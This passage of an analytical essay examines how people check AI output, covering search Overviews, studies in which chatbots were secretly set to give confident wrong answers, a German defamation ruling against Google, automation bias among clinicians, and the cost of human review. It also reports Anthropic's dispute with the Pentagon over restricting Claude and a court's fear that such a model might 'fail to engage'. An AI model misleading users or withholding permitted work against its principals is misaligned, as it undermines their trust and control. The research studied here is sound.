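These figures come from a preliminary draft. In a 2026 article for ProMarket, Agarwal and Sen revise the estimated fall in clicks from 38% to 39.8%.

People in this experiment opened an outside page on 28% of searches with an Overview, compared with about 9% of visits in Pew's data. One reason may be that the extension recorded clicks directly, while Pew inferred them from the next address a person visited. The proportional drop in clicks is nearly the same in both, at about two-fifths.

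Hiding AI Overviews did not change how satisfied people were with Google or how easily they felt they found information. Over 95% either noticed no change to the page or weren't sure. But satisfaction is a poor measure of accuracy, because readers who believe a wrong answer have no reason to be dissatisfied with it.

People describe themselves as more careful than these records suggest. In a 2025 Reuters Institute survey of six countries, about a third of those who had seen AI answers in search said they always or often clicked through to the sources. Some may have been thinking of the searches that mattered to them, since a person might reasonably check the source for a drug dose but not for a film's running time. Neither Pew nor Agarwal and Sen looked at those searches separately.

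Even so, readers catch few errors by following the links. Xu and colleagues found that 2.7% of claims contradicted a cited page, and most of these will go unnoticed if, as in Pew's data, readers click on a source in only about 1 visit in 100.

### How often people follow a wrong answer

A reader can also catch an error by thinking about the answer. *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial* (Shaw and Nave, 2026) reports three experiments on how often people do this, using puzzles whose tempting answer is wrong. In the best-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5.

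Participants had seven puzzles to solve and could open a chat with GPT-4o beside each one. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give the right answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, each with a short, confident explanation.

The first experiment had 359 participants in a university laboratory, two-thirds of whom had a chatbot. Those participants opened the chat on slightly more than half of the puzzles. When the chatbot gave them a wrong answer, they followed it 79.8% of the time. Shaw and Nave call this "cognitive surrender", meaning adopting an AI's answer with little or no scrutiny.

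| Share of puzzles solved | Without AI | AI had the right answer | AI had the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1 | 45.8% | 71.0% | 31.5% |
| Experiment 3, no pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Experiment 3, with pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

(The last two columns include puzzles for which people never opened the chat.)

The 79.8% overstates the chatbot's influence, because many of these people would have made the same mistake alone. Participants without AI got 54% of the puzzles wrong, and the chatbot's wrong answer was the intuitive one. The drop in puzzles solved, from 45.8% to 31.5%, is a better measure of the harm.

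Using the chatbot was also reasonable. Based on the first experiment's figures, a chatbot that was right on more than about 36% of the puzzles would have raised people's scores overall if they used it in the same way. But people were poor at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, following 92.7% of the right ones and 79.8% of the wrong ones. Having the chatbot made them more confident (77% on average, against 65% without it), and their confidence did not fall significantly when they received more wrong answers.

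The second experiment gave some participants only 30 seconds per puzzle. They solved fewer puzzles, but they followed wrong answers about as often as people with unlimited time (72.3% against 74.6%). In the third, some participants earned 20 cents and a lottery entry for each correct answer and learned after each puzzle whether they had been right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, while the others rejected 20.0%. The design can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, and people who use a search engine seldom get either.

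A later experiment used a model that was usually wrong on the questions asked, so that relying on it would not be sensible. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* reports that 27% of answers were correct without AI and 9% with it. With AI, the share of people willing to admit they didn't know fell from 44% to 3%. Payment raised AI users' accuracy only to 16%, and the share willing to admit they didn't know only to 8%. A model that guesses may make its users less willing to admit they don't know, though developers can train models to decline to answer more often.

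Shaw cautions in PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* that controlled puzzles don't give a complete picture of how people use AI. A puzzle contains everything needed to find the mistake, so its errors should be easier to catch than a wrong date in a web search. But participants had no source to consult and only a small payment at stake, and people may take more care over a question about their own health.

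### Is it enough that users can check?

In 2026 Google defended itself against a lawsuit by arguing that users could check its AI Overviews. Two publishers in Munich, a parent company and its subsidiary, had sued over Overviews that appeared when people searched for them. According to TCI Law's *Google Is Liable for AI-Generated Summaries* (2026), the searches included words such as "scam". One Overview began by confirming that the company was "known for dubious business practices", then listed warning signs and gave advice to customers.

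The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026) explains that Google's system had confused the publishers with disreputable companies, associating the publishers with scams, subscription traps and phone calls that never took place. The publishers had no connection to these practices, and none of the linked pages connected them to those companies. They sent Google a formal demand to stop, and sued after it failed to respond adequately.

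On 28 May 2026 the Regional Court of Munich I (case 26 O 869/26) granted most of what they asked for. Its interim injunction bars Google from repeating the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Google loses host privilege for AI Overviews on three grounds in Munich* (2026). The Overviews had already disappeared, but the court held that nothing prevented the system from generating the same statements again. It ordered Google to pay 80% of the legal costs.

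German courts had previously treated a search engine as a guide to what other people publish. It could be liable only indirectly, and it had no duty to check results in advance, because such a duty would make search engines unworkable. The Munich court gave three reasons for treating an Overview differently:

- An Overview evaluates and combines web pages in its own words and with its own structure, whereas a list of results points to what others wrote.
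- These Overviews contained claims that none of the linked pages made, so the claims could only be Google's.
- The publishers would otherwise have had no effective remedy. They couldn't sue the websites, which had said nothing false about them, and the old rules gave them little hope against Google.

According to the headnote to the published judgment, LG München I (2026), the Overviews are Google's own content and are not covered by the protections that the EU's Digital Services Act gives hosting services and search engines. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, calls the theory of liability unusual, though the falsehood itself was ordinary.

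At the hearing, Google argued that users know not to trust AI output blindly and could have checked the linked pages. The court replied that whoever makes a statement is not normally excused just because others could disprove it with further research. It compared the Overview to a newspaper teaser, for which a publisher is liable if readers can understand it without the article. It also pointed out that the feature would be much less useful if everyone regarded it as unreliable. Google promotes Overviews as a quick way to get an answer, so it can hardly assume that people will read the sources.

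A reader who checked the answer would have found pages about real scams by other companies, and would have had to read all of them to be sure that none mentioned the publishers. The publishers could not make potential customers do this. A warning may help readers who heed it, but it does little for someone the answer defames. The court considered Google the only party able to check the statements, at least by comparing them with the pages they came from.

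The ruling concerns a company's reputation, so it doesn't make Google liable to a reader who relies on a wrong date or a misleading blood test range. It is also an interim decision by a first-instance court. Google told The Decoder on 11 June 2026 that it was reviewing the decision, which was "not yet final", and repeated that people can "dig deeper and verify". It did not say whether it would appeal.

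A Canadian tribunal had rejected a similar defence in February 2024, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada*. Jake Moffatt's grandmother had died, and the airline's chatbot told him he could buy a ticket and apply for the bereavement discount afterwards. The chatbot's answer linked to an airline web page that contradicted it. Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have read that page. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a company's website against another, and it awarded him about C$812, including interest and fees.

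An American court gave more weight to warnings. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist had received a false answer from ChatGPT that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, a radio host, of embezzlement. In May 2025 a judge in Georgia ruled for OpenAI, partly because ChatGPT's warnings about errors meant that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the output as fact. The journalist had checked the claim and never published it. The judge also found that Walters had not shown negligence or any harm, so the case doesn't establish that a warning alone would have been enough, or what a court would decide about a false answer that many people saw and believed.

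### Why reviewers stop looking

A professional reviewer has training, a duty to check and often access to the original documents, but can still struggle to stay attentive. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge observed that engineers automate a process because they consider people unreliable, and then ask a person to watch for the machine's failures. Even a highly motivated person, she wrote, can't keep close watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens.

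Bainbridge added that operators who seldom do the task themselves lose the skill they need to judge the machine. This may have happened at four Polish centres that introduced AI to help doctors spot growths during colonoscopies. Budzyń and colleagues reported in 2025 that doctors working without AI found precancerous growths in 28.4% of patients before the centres introduced it and 22.4% afterwards. The study was observational, so another change at the same time may explain the drop.

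*Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the later experiments. It distinguishes complacency, in which people fail to monitor a machine properly, from automation bias, which can lead them to miss a problem because the machine didn't flag it or to follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence. Both affect experts as well as beginners, and neither practice nor instructions reliably prevent them. Complacency appears mainly when other tasks compete for attention, as they do in most hospitals and law offices. People also miss more failures when a machine is consistently reliable than when its reliability varies.

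Rarity alone makes errors harder to find. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, volunteers searched cluttered pictures for tools, much as a security officer searches an X-ray of a bag. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only 1% of the pictures did.

A more accurate AI may still let fewer errors through in total. Among 1,000 pictures, the volunteers would miss 35 tools if 500 were present and 3 if only 10 were. But a reviewer who catches most errors when they are common may catch a much smaller share once the AI improves and errors become rare. An organisation that tests its reviewers with many planted mistakes could therefore overestimate how well they will do in ordinary work.

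### Doctors who received wrong advice

In several experiments, researchers have given clinicians wrong AI advice to see whether they would reject it. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) randomly divided 44 doctors in Pakistan into two groups and gave each doctor six written cases. Both groups could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, but for one group the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three cases. Doctors with error-free recommendations averaged 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with the planted errors averaged 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points. If the difference came entirely from the three cases with planted errors, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

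All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. The training may have helped, since there was no untrained group to compare them with, but it clearly didn't fully protect them from bad advice. Part of the gap between the two groups also comes from the loss of good advice, because the comparison group had correct recommendations on every case. A group without AI would have shown how much harm the bad advice did by itself.

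Jabbour and colleagues (2023) asked 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to diagnose patients with acute breathing failure, using written cases and chest X-rays. The clinicians first worked without AI, and their accuracy was 73.0%. It was about 11 points lower when they used a deliberately biased AI model. Showing them the area of the X-ray that had influenced the model did not significantly reduce this loss of accuracy, even where the highlighted area had nothing to do with the diagnosis.

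Experience offers some protection against misleading AI suggestions. Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists classify mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. The most experienced were right 82% and 46% of the time, so even they misclassified more than half of the mammograms that came with a wrong suggestion, despite having the images in front of them.

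The last two experiments used AI that classifies images, so they are less direct evidence about chatbots and AI notes. In all three, the clinicians knew they were in a study and that no patient would be harmed. They might have been more careful when treating real patients, or less careful if they were busy. None of the experiments shows how often doctors would catch one wrong sentence in a long, mostly accurate note.

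### Does adding a person improve the result?

Reviewers can correct an AI system's errors, but they can also change its correct answers to wrong ones. Suppose the system gets 90 of 100 cases right. If a reviewer corrects five of the ten errors but changes six correct answers to wrong ones, only 89 cases are right after the review.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments that compared people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself, by a modest 0.23 standard deviations. It fell short in tasks that involved a decision but showed gains in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text. The combination tended to beat both people alone and AI alone when people were better than the AI at the task, and to fall short of the AI alone when the AI was better.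 People who are better than the AI at a task can presumably judge more accurately when to overrule it.

The experiments in that analysis appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so few involved modern chatbots. Later results fit the pattern fairly well. In a trial by Everett and colleagues (2025), 70 American clinicians who worked with a specially designed chatbot averaged 82–85% diagnostic accuracy, compared with 75% for clinicians using conventional resources. The chatbot alone scored 90%, which was not significantly different from the score of the clinicians who used it. In the earlier experiment by Bean and colleagues, members of the public did no better with a chatbot than without one.

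These results are a serious objection to the idea that a human reviewer always makes AI safer. They apply less clearly to the errors that reached police reports and court filings, because in most of the experiments the person had to weigh the AI's judgement against their own, with no way to look up the answer. A lawyer can look up whether a case exists without being better than the AI at law. Reviewers should do best on names, dates, quotations and references, provided they look at a source. They are less dependable on a diagnosis or a risk assessment, where their own opinion may be the only check.

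### What helps people find errors

One approach is to have reviewers form a judgement before they see the AI's answer. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested this with 199 people who planned meals with a simulated AI. People who had to decide first, wait for the advice or ask for it followed wrong advice less often than people who saw the advice and an explanation straight away. They also liked these designs less, so a company that wants satisfied users has a reason not to adopt them.

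Deciding first can also make people too attached to their own view. Fogliato and colleagues (2022) found that veterinary radiologists who recorded a provisional reading before seeing the AI's were less likely to agree with the AI, whether or not it was right. In Everett and colleagues' trial, clinicians who gave their diagnosis before the chatbot did scored 82%, while those who saw its diagnosis first scored 85%, a difference that could be due to chance. Deciding first helps reviewers resist bad advice but may also lead them to reject good advice, so it suits tasks where accepting an error is worse than rejecting a correct answer. Reviewers must also do much of the work that the AI was supposed to save them.

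Marking uncertain passages directs readers' attention to where errors are most likely. Spatharioti and colleagues (2025) had people research cars with an AI search tool that sometimes gave wrong figures. Colour-coding the figures by the model's confidence helped people notice the wrong ones. Kim and colleagues (2024) found that people agreed less with an AI system's medical answers, and got more questions right, when the answers included phrases such as "I'm not sure, but". Both methods depend on how well the model's confidence matches its accuracy. If a model is confident about a false statement, the statement carries no warning, and readers may be even less likely to check it.

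Careful checking seems to require more time, but more time alone isn't enough. Shaw and Nave's participants followed wrong answers about as often without a time limit as with one, and improved only when they also received money and feedback. But the puzzles in that study took a minute or two, and some documents take hours to read. A reviewer with ten minutes to check a summary of a long document can't find out what the summary left out.

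In *Supporting Humans in Evaluating AI Summaries of Legal Depositions*, Farzi, Dietz and Lewis (2026) built a prototype to help lawyers check AI summaries of depositions, the transcripts of witnesses' sworn testimony before a trial. They set it up with nine public transcripts that averaged about 3,760 lines, or 150 pages at the usual 25 lines per page.

The prototype works in three steps:

- A language model extracts key facts from the transcript as short sentences, which Farzi and colleagues call nuggets, and records the page and line numbers that support each one.
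- A model compares the summary with this list and rates each fact as fully present, partly present or missing.
- It checks whether the passages cited in the summary support its statements, and highlights those that may lack support.

In the prototype, the lawyer sees the summary beside the transcript and can click a fact to jump to the supporting lines. In one example, a summary stated that a life insurance policy was worth $10 million. The cited testimony contained the amount but did not mention life insurance, so the prototype marked the citation as insufficient. It can also compare two summaries, using colours to show which facts they share and which appear in only one.

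The list of missing facts is the most useful part of the design because it can reveal omissions. But the prototype uses a language model to make the list, so any fact in the transcript that the model fails to identify will not be listed. Highlighting could also encourage automation bias, since a lawyer with little time may read only the flagged sentences and assume the rest are sound.

Farzi and colleagues demonstrated their tool but did not test it with lawyers, so nobody knows yet whether it helps them catch more errors. One of the three researchers works at Nextpoint, the legal software company that funded the project. They cite a 2021 study by Norkute and colleagues in which legal experts trusted AI summaries more and edited them faster when the tool highlighted the source text. Neither result shows that the experts found more mistakes. They may have edited faster because they reached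 the right passage sooner, or because they trusted the summary and checked less of it. To find out which, researchers would have to plant known errors in the summaries and count how many of them the lawyers found with and without the tool.

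## When the cost of an error justifies human supervision

An argument that starts from a wrong museum date and ends with a person checking police reports needs several premises:

1. Serious uses rely on the same kind of model as everyday ones.
2. The causes of error do not depend on what is at stake.
3. A wrong answer looks like a right one.
4. An error costs more in a serious use.

The four premises alone don't support the conclusion that a person should check the output before anyone acts on it, because checking takes time and reviewers miss errors. The check must also prevent enough harm to justify the time it takes, and that depends on numbers that differ from one use to the next.

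### How well the premises hold

In the cases that became public, the models were often the same ones the public uses. West Midlands Police used Copilot, the lawyers in *Mata* used ChatGPT, and Deloitte's team used GPT-4o. But a model is only one part of a product, and developers adapt it. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), American defence agencies use Claude Gov, versions of Anthropic's Claude made for national security work. In 2025 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention used the ordinary commercial version, which refused some of the agency's prompts. Many systems used in serious decisions, such as those that classify mammograms, are not language models, so evidence about hallucination has little relevance to them.

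A model makes errors for the same reasons in a courtroom as in a quiz. It calculates the next token in the same way, and it lacks any fact it never learned. Serious questions may be harder, because they often concern one patient or one recent event that the training text hardly covers. Yet the error rate can depend on the stakes, since developers can take more care with some subjects. Health answers were the best supported of any topic in the audit by Xu and colleagues, and Google showed Overviews on only 9.6% of queries about law and government, compared with 13.7% overall.

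This extra care is a good reason not to apply an average error rate to medical searches. But the answers still need checking, because about one health claim in 20 lacked support, and a supported answer can leave out something a patient needs to know. Google's stricter standards for health also don't apply when a police officer asks a general AI office assistant about a football match.

Wrong answers usually look like right ones, although some products now mark uncertain passages or decline to answer. How long an error stays hidden depends on its type. For example, an invented court case is easier to discover than a real one that a summary misdescribes.

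Errors in serious uses cause larger losses on average, but many errors in serious documents are harmless. In Asgari and colleagues' study of AI-written clinical notes, fewer than half of the invented sentences were major errors. An organisation that assumes every error will be a disaster will overestimate what a check is worth.

### Why an error rate does not transfer

The Bob Marley answer shows that a search product can state something false and attach links to it, but a hospital can't use it to estimate how often its own software will do the same. That is because Google has to answer an enormous number of searches within seconds and at low cost, while a hospital can pay for a larger model, restrict it to approved documents and wait a minute for the result.

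A specialised tool may make errors far less often than the 9% that Oumi measured for AI Overviews. Some may make them more often, as the results of Lexis+ AI on difficult legal questions suggest. Nobody could have predicted those results from a test of trivia questions.

An organisation has to measure the error rate of its own system on its own work. If staff check 300 random outputs and find no errors, they can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 1%, because a system with a 1% error rate would produce 300 correct outputs in a row only 5% of the time (0.99^300). If the checkers catch only half of the errors, that upper limit rises to about 2%. A short trial that finds no errors is weak evidence when a single error could be very damaging.

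Whether human review is justified also depends on how often people make mistakes without the tool. In the Vals AI test of legal research, the AI products scored higher than the lawyers. Where a tool makes fewer or less serious errors than the person it replaces, adopting it can reduce harm even if nobody checks the output. That alone is not a reason to stop reviewing, since law firms have always had senior lawyers check the work of junior ones. A widely used model can also repeat the same mistake in every office that uses it, whereas people in different offices tend to make different mistakes.

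### Working out when a check pays

A simple rule shows what a check must achieve. Reviewing an output pays when

p × d × L > c

where

- p is the share of outputs that contain an error;
- d is the chance that the reviewer catches and corrects an error;
- L is the average loss from an error that nobody catches;
- c is the cost of reviewing one output.

Suppose 9% of outputs are wrong, reviewers catch half of the errors and each review costs £2. Checking every output is then better than checking none if the average error costs more than £2/(0.09 × 0.5), or about £44.

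Among 1,000 such outputs, 90 contain errors. Reviewers catch 45 of them at a cost of £2,000 and miss the other 45. If each uncaught error costs £1,000, the review prevents £45,000 of losses, but the missed errors still cost another £45,000. Review can therefore be worth its cost even when the system should not be used.

To decide whether to use the tool at all, the organisation also needs to know what the tool is worth. Suppose that each output saves £20 of work and that staff working without the tool would make no errors.

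| Loss from one error | Net value per output, no review | Net value per output, with review | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| £20 | £18.20 | £17.10 | Use without review |
| £200 | £2 | £9 | Use with review |
| £1,000 | −£70 | −£27 | Do not use |

With these figures, review makes sense when an error costs between £44 and £400. Above £400, the errors that reviewers miss cost more than the tool saves, assuming that staff working without it would make no mistakes. If they would make an error in 3% of cases, the limit rises to £1,200. If reviewers instead look up the original source, and this costs £5 but catches 95% of errors, the limit rises to about £3,300, even compared with staff who never make mistakes.

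If reviewers also changed 2% of the correct outputs to wrong ones, the break-even loss for the £2 review would rise from £44 to about £75. If they changed 5%, they would introduce more errors than they removed, so even a free review would do harm.

Many people will object to putting a price on liberty or health, but the same calculation can show what price a decision implies without anyone setting one first. At these rates, an organisation that skips a £2 check is treating the average error as if it costs less than £44.

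The rule also depends on the same party paying for the check and bearing the loss, which is often not the case. West Midlands Police would have paid for an officer's time to look up West Ham's fixtures, but Maccabi's supporters were kept out of the match. A council saves money when a social worker skims an AI-written case note, but the family in the note bears the risk. An organisation in that position has a reason to check too little, which is an argument for professional or legal duties to check.

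### What happens as accuracy rises

Rising accuracy is an argument for less review. If reviewers still catch half of the errors when only 1% of outputs are wrong, the loss an error must cause for review to break even rises from £44 to £400. Review may then no longer be worth its cost for a routine letter, but it will still be justified for a dose of medicine or a criminal charge.

But people are more likely to miss rare things. The next table compares reviewers who always catch half the errors with reviewers whose attention fades. The falling detection rates are invented, since nobody has measured them for long AI-written documents.

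| Outputs with an error | Break-even loss if reviewers always catch half | Falling detection rate | Break-even loss with that rate | Errors left per 1,000 outputs with that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | £44 | 50% | £44 | 45 |
| 3% | £133 | 35% | £190 | about 20 |
| 1% | £400 | 20% | £1,000 | 8 |
| 0.1% | £4,000 | 5% | £40,000 | about 1 |

Here the more accurate system is still safer, because the error rate falls faster than reviewers' attention does, but this isn't guaranteed. If the error rate fell from 9% to 5%, and reviewers who had caught half the errors grew so trusting that they caught only 5%, about 48 errors per 1,000 outputs would get through instead of 45. An organisation that upgrades its AI tool should therefore remeasure both the tool's error rate and the share of errors its reviewers catch.

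The table also shows that when the error rate is 0.1% and reviewers detect 5% of errors, they read 20,000 outputs, at a cost of £40,000, to catch one error. That money would probably prevent more harm if it were spent on carefully checking the few outputs where a mistake would be most serious.

### Choosing a form of supervision

Reading every output is only one way to supervise a tool, and it isn't always the best.

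| Method | Works best for | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| A person checks every output | Decisions that are costly and hard to undo | Slow, and attention fades when errors are rare |
| A person checks a sample | Large numbers of similar, low-cost outputs | Errors in the unchecked outputs get through |
| A person compares the output with an independent source | Names, dates, quotations and references | Predictions and judgements have no source to look up |
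| A person reviews the decision afterwards | Decisions that are easy to reverse | Somebody may already have suffered harm |
| A program checks the output | Dead links and claims that a source does not support | A false source passes |
| The model declines when unsure | Questions that a person can take over | Does not catch confident errors |
| Nobody uses the tool | Facts that a reliable record already holds | Loses any benefit the tool would bring |

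Sampling mainly measures how common errors are. If an office produces 1,000 outputs a week and checks 50 of them, it can catch at most about 5% of the errors. But if 9% of the outputs are wrong, a perfect checker has less than a 1% chance of finding no error in the 50 (0.91^50), so the office will soon know that it has a problem. At an error rate of 1%, the checker would find nothing in about 60% of weeks. Sampling is therefore suited to frequent, minor errors, but it can easily miss rare errors that do serious harm.

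Checking an answer against an independent source improves accuracy more than rereading the same text or asking a second chatbot. Reviewing decisions afterwards takes less work because reviewers look only at cases that someone has questioned, but it depends on the affected person finding out about the error and on the organisation keeping the original material.

A program that tests links costs almost nothing per document, so it makes sense to run one on everything and save people's time for errors that a program can't detect. Abstention can also save time. The reasoning behind the proposed scoring rule for benchmarks applies to money too. If a right answer is worth £B and a wrong one loses £L, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above L/(L + B). With a benefit of £20 and a loss of £180, the threshold is 90%. The model passes the other questions to a person, who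 then spends more time on difficult cases and less on watching for a rare mistake.

Sometimes the best choice is not to use a language model. If West Midlands Police had used a fixture list instead, they would have had no AI answer to review.

### The risk that review excuses a bad system

Requiring human review can make a poor system look acceptable. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies, and argues that most research suggests people can't perform the oversight these policies expect. It argues that the policies therefore create a "false sense of security" and let agencies adopt tools that they would otherwise have had to improve or reject.

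One of Green's examples is *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case about COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. The Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult its scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this reasoning circular. He argues that judges have no reason to consult a score that may never change a sentence, and that if the score may change one, the court needed to ask whether it was good enough.

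Green also argues that human review shifts blame onto the reviewers. After the Detroit police wrongly arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the officers who ran the investigation. Yet the chief had said that the system was wrong 96% of the time. Green considers the leaders and companies who chose to use such a system more responsible than the officers. The same concern applies to the warning to British social workers about legal action over errors in AI notes.

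One reply is that much of this evidence concerns predictions. A judge can't look up whether a defendant will commit another crime the way a lawyer can look up whether a case exists. Green was writing before ChatGPT, and his pessimism applies less to invented references than to risk scores. It still applies to AI output that calls for judgement, such as a summary of how dangerous a group of football fans is.

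Another reply is that removing the reviewer could make matters worse. Green agrees and doesn't propose it. He accepts that better training and design may improve human oversight, and calls the possible extent of the improvement an open question. His proposal is to make agencies prove their case before they adopt an algorithm:

- The agency explains in writing why the algorithm suits the decision. Some uses, such as facial recognition by police, he would ban outright.
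- It shows by experiment that people can oversee the algorithm and that decisions improve. He suggests starting with members of the public, because such studies are quick, and then testing the staff who would use it.
- It publishes the evidence, and the public or an elected body decides whether to approve the algorithm.
- It continues to monitor how staff use the algorithm after adoption.

Green would leave a decision entirely to people when it requires individual judgement and the algorithm is untrustworthy. When the decision is routine and the algorithm is trustworthy, he would rely mainly on the algorithm, and he warns that too much human involvement could make such decisions worse.

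The experiments he demands fit the cost rule well, because they would replace a guess about d with a measurement. But a small office could not afford to run them for every tool, and they would not cover a tool that nobody had approved. The use of Copilot at West Midlands Police was apparently unauthorised, so an approval process would have helped there only if the force had also blocked the program or trained staff not to use it.

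Green also believes that some systems, such as those used for surveillance, would be unjust even if they were perfectly accurate. Removing every hallucination would not address this objection, and he believes that effective reviewers would only make such systems easier to defend.

### What the EU and the legal profession require

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Under Article 14, developers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, interpret their output, reject or reverse that output, and stop the system. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. Under Article 26, organisations that use a high-risk system must assign its oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

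The Act has a stricter rule for systems that identify people at a distance, for example by their faces. At least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although EU or national law can exempt police and border authorities from this requirement on the grounds that it is disproportionate.

Two groups of AI systems count as high-risk. The first is AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices and some machinery. The second is AI intended for listed uses in sensitive areas, including education, employment, public benefits, credit, policing, migration and the courts. A system in the second group can be exempt from the high-risk label if it performs only a narrow or preparatory task and does not profile people.

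Article 14 would not cover many of the publicly known errors, because the high-risk category depends largely on what the developer intends the system to do. An officer who uses a general assistant to look up a football match does not normally make it a high-risk system. The section on courts covers tools for judges and others who decide disputes, so it does not cover a lawyer's use of ChatGPT to find precedents. The Act also excludes AI used only for military purposes.

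Green criticised the 2021 draft of the EU AI Act for calling human oversight "strictly necessary" without requiring evidence that it worked. The final Article 14 requires effective oversight and mentions automation bias, which partly addresses his objection. But it doesn't set a minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch or require developers to test reviewers with planted mistakes.

Most of these duties were to apply from August 2026, but the National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had postponed them. They will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the listed sensitive uses and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Until then, the duty to check AI output in Europe comes mostly from other laws, employers and professional rules.

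The American Bar Association's *Formal Opinion 512* (2024) covers lawyers' use of generative AI, whatever the tool's intended purpose. It advises that a lawyer who relies on such a tool without enough independent verification may breach the duty of competence. How much is enough depends on the tool and the task. A lawyer who has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate may not need to read the full set. Before submitting material to a court, however, the lawyer must review the output, including its citations, and correct any errors.

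The opinion is advisory, because each state sets its own binding rules. It allows sampling for a large set of similar documents but calls for a full check where a false statement could mislead a judge. This ties the amount of checking to the harm an error could do more closely than a blanket instruction to check everything would.

### A developer's case against autonomous weapons

In early 2026 Anthropic argued that its own model, Claude, was too unreliable for lethal autonomous warfare. The US Department of Defense had asked the company in late 2025 to accept "all lawful uses" of Claude. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but refused to drop those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. It objected to surveillance mainly on civil liberties grounds, while its main concern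 about autonomous weapons was reliability.

*Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026) sets out Anthropic's position on fully autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that select and attack targets with no human involvement. Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote that today's leading AI systems "are simply not reliable enough" to power these weapons and lack the judgement of trained soldiers. He supported the partly autonomous weapons in use in Ukraine and accepted that fully autonomous ones might become critical to national defence. He said that Anthropic had offered to work with the Department to make the systems more reliable, and that the Department had not accepted.

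The Department replied that a supplier should not decide this. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said it did not want to develop weapons that operate without human involvement and was asking only to use the model for all lawful purposes, according to ARY News' *Anthropic cannot accede to Pentagon's request in AI safeguards dispute, CEO says*. Pete Hegseth, who heads the Department, met Amodei on 24 February. By Anthropic's undisputed account, he called the company's concerns "understandable" but said the Department had other suppliers, none of which would ever hold "any veto power" over it. Hegseth later wrote that the Department must have "full, unrestricted access" to Anthropic's models for every lawful purpose, Breaking Defense reports. Emil Michael, the under secretary who had negotiated with Amodei, accused him of wanting to control the military personally, according to Fortune's *Pentagon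 brands Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei a liar with a God complex* (2026).

Amodei's argument has the same gap as the argument from everyday errors. He gave no error rate for choosing targets and did not say how low it would have to be. Anthropic trained and tested Claude, so it knows more about the model's failures than outsiders do, but outsiders can't check Anthropic's judgement from the statement. Audits of search answers don't help, because they don't measure whether a model can tell a soldier from a civilian. The size and permanence of the loss do support his position, because even a low error rate can justify a great deal of checking when an error kills someone.

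Human review can also cause deaths through delay. If a person needs 30 seconds to approve a response to a missile that will arrive in 20, the missile will hit before they approve it. Failing to fire can be an error too. The rule for deciding when a check is worthwhile still works, but c must then include the harm from delay, which in some defensive uses could outweigh the harm from the errors a person would catch.

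The government designated Anthropic a supply chain risk, and two courts have ruled differently in separate cases under different laws. In August the California court held that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, but left the Department of War free to choose its suppliers. In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld a designation by two votes to one. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the majority thought the Department reasonably feared a defence system built on Claude might "fail to engage", because Anthropic could enforce its restrictions through training. The dissenting judge, Karen LeCraft Henderson, thought Congress had aimed the law at threats such as foreign sabotage, not at an American company that openly builds in safety limits. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's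 *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, Anthropic asked in October for the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request in November.

Anthropic cited unpredictability as a reason to keep people in control of weapons, but it also became an argument for the government. At the appeal hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the majority opinion, said the model "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. He thought this supported the Department's right to distrust the product. But the government conceded in the California case that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, so replacing Claude with a competitor's model would not remove the problem.

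In public, both sides accepted that people should stay involved in the use of weapons for now, but they disagreed about whether a contract should guarantee it. Neither Parnell's assurance nor Amodei's definition specifies how much the person must do. An operator who has a few seconds to approve each target on a long list is involved in the decision, but may have no time to look at any evidence except the software's recommendation.
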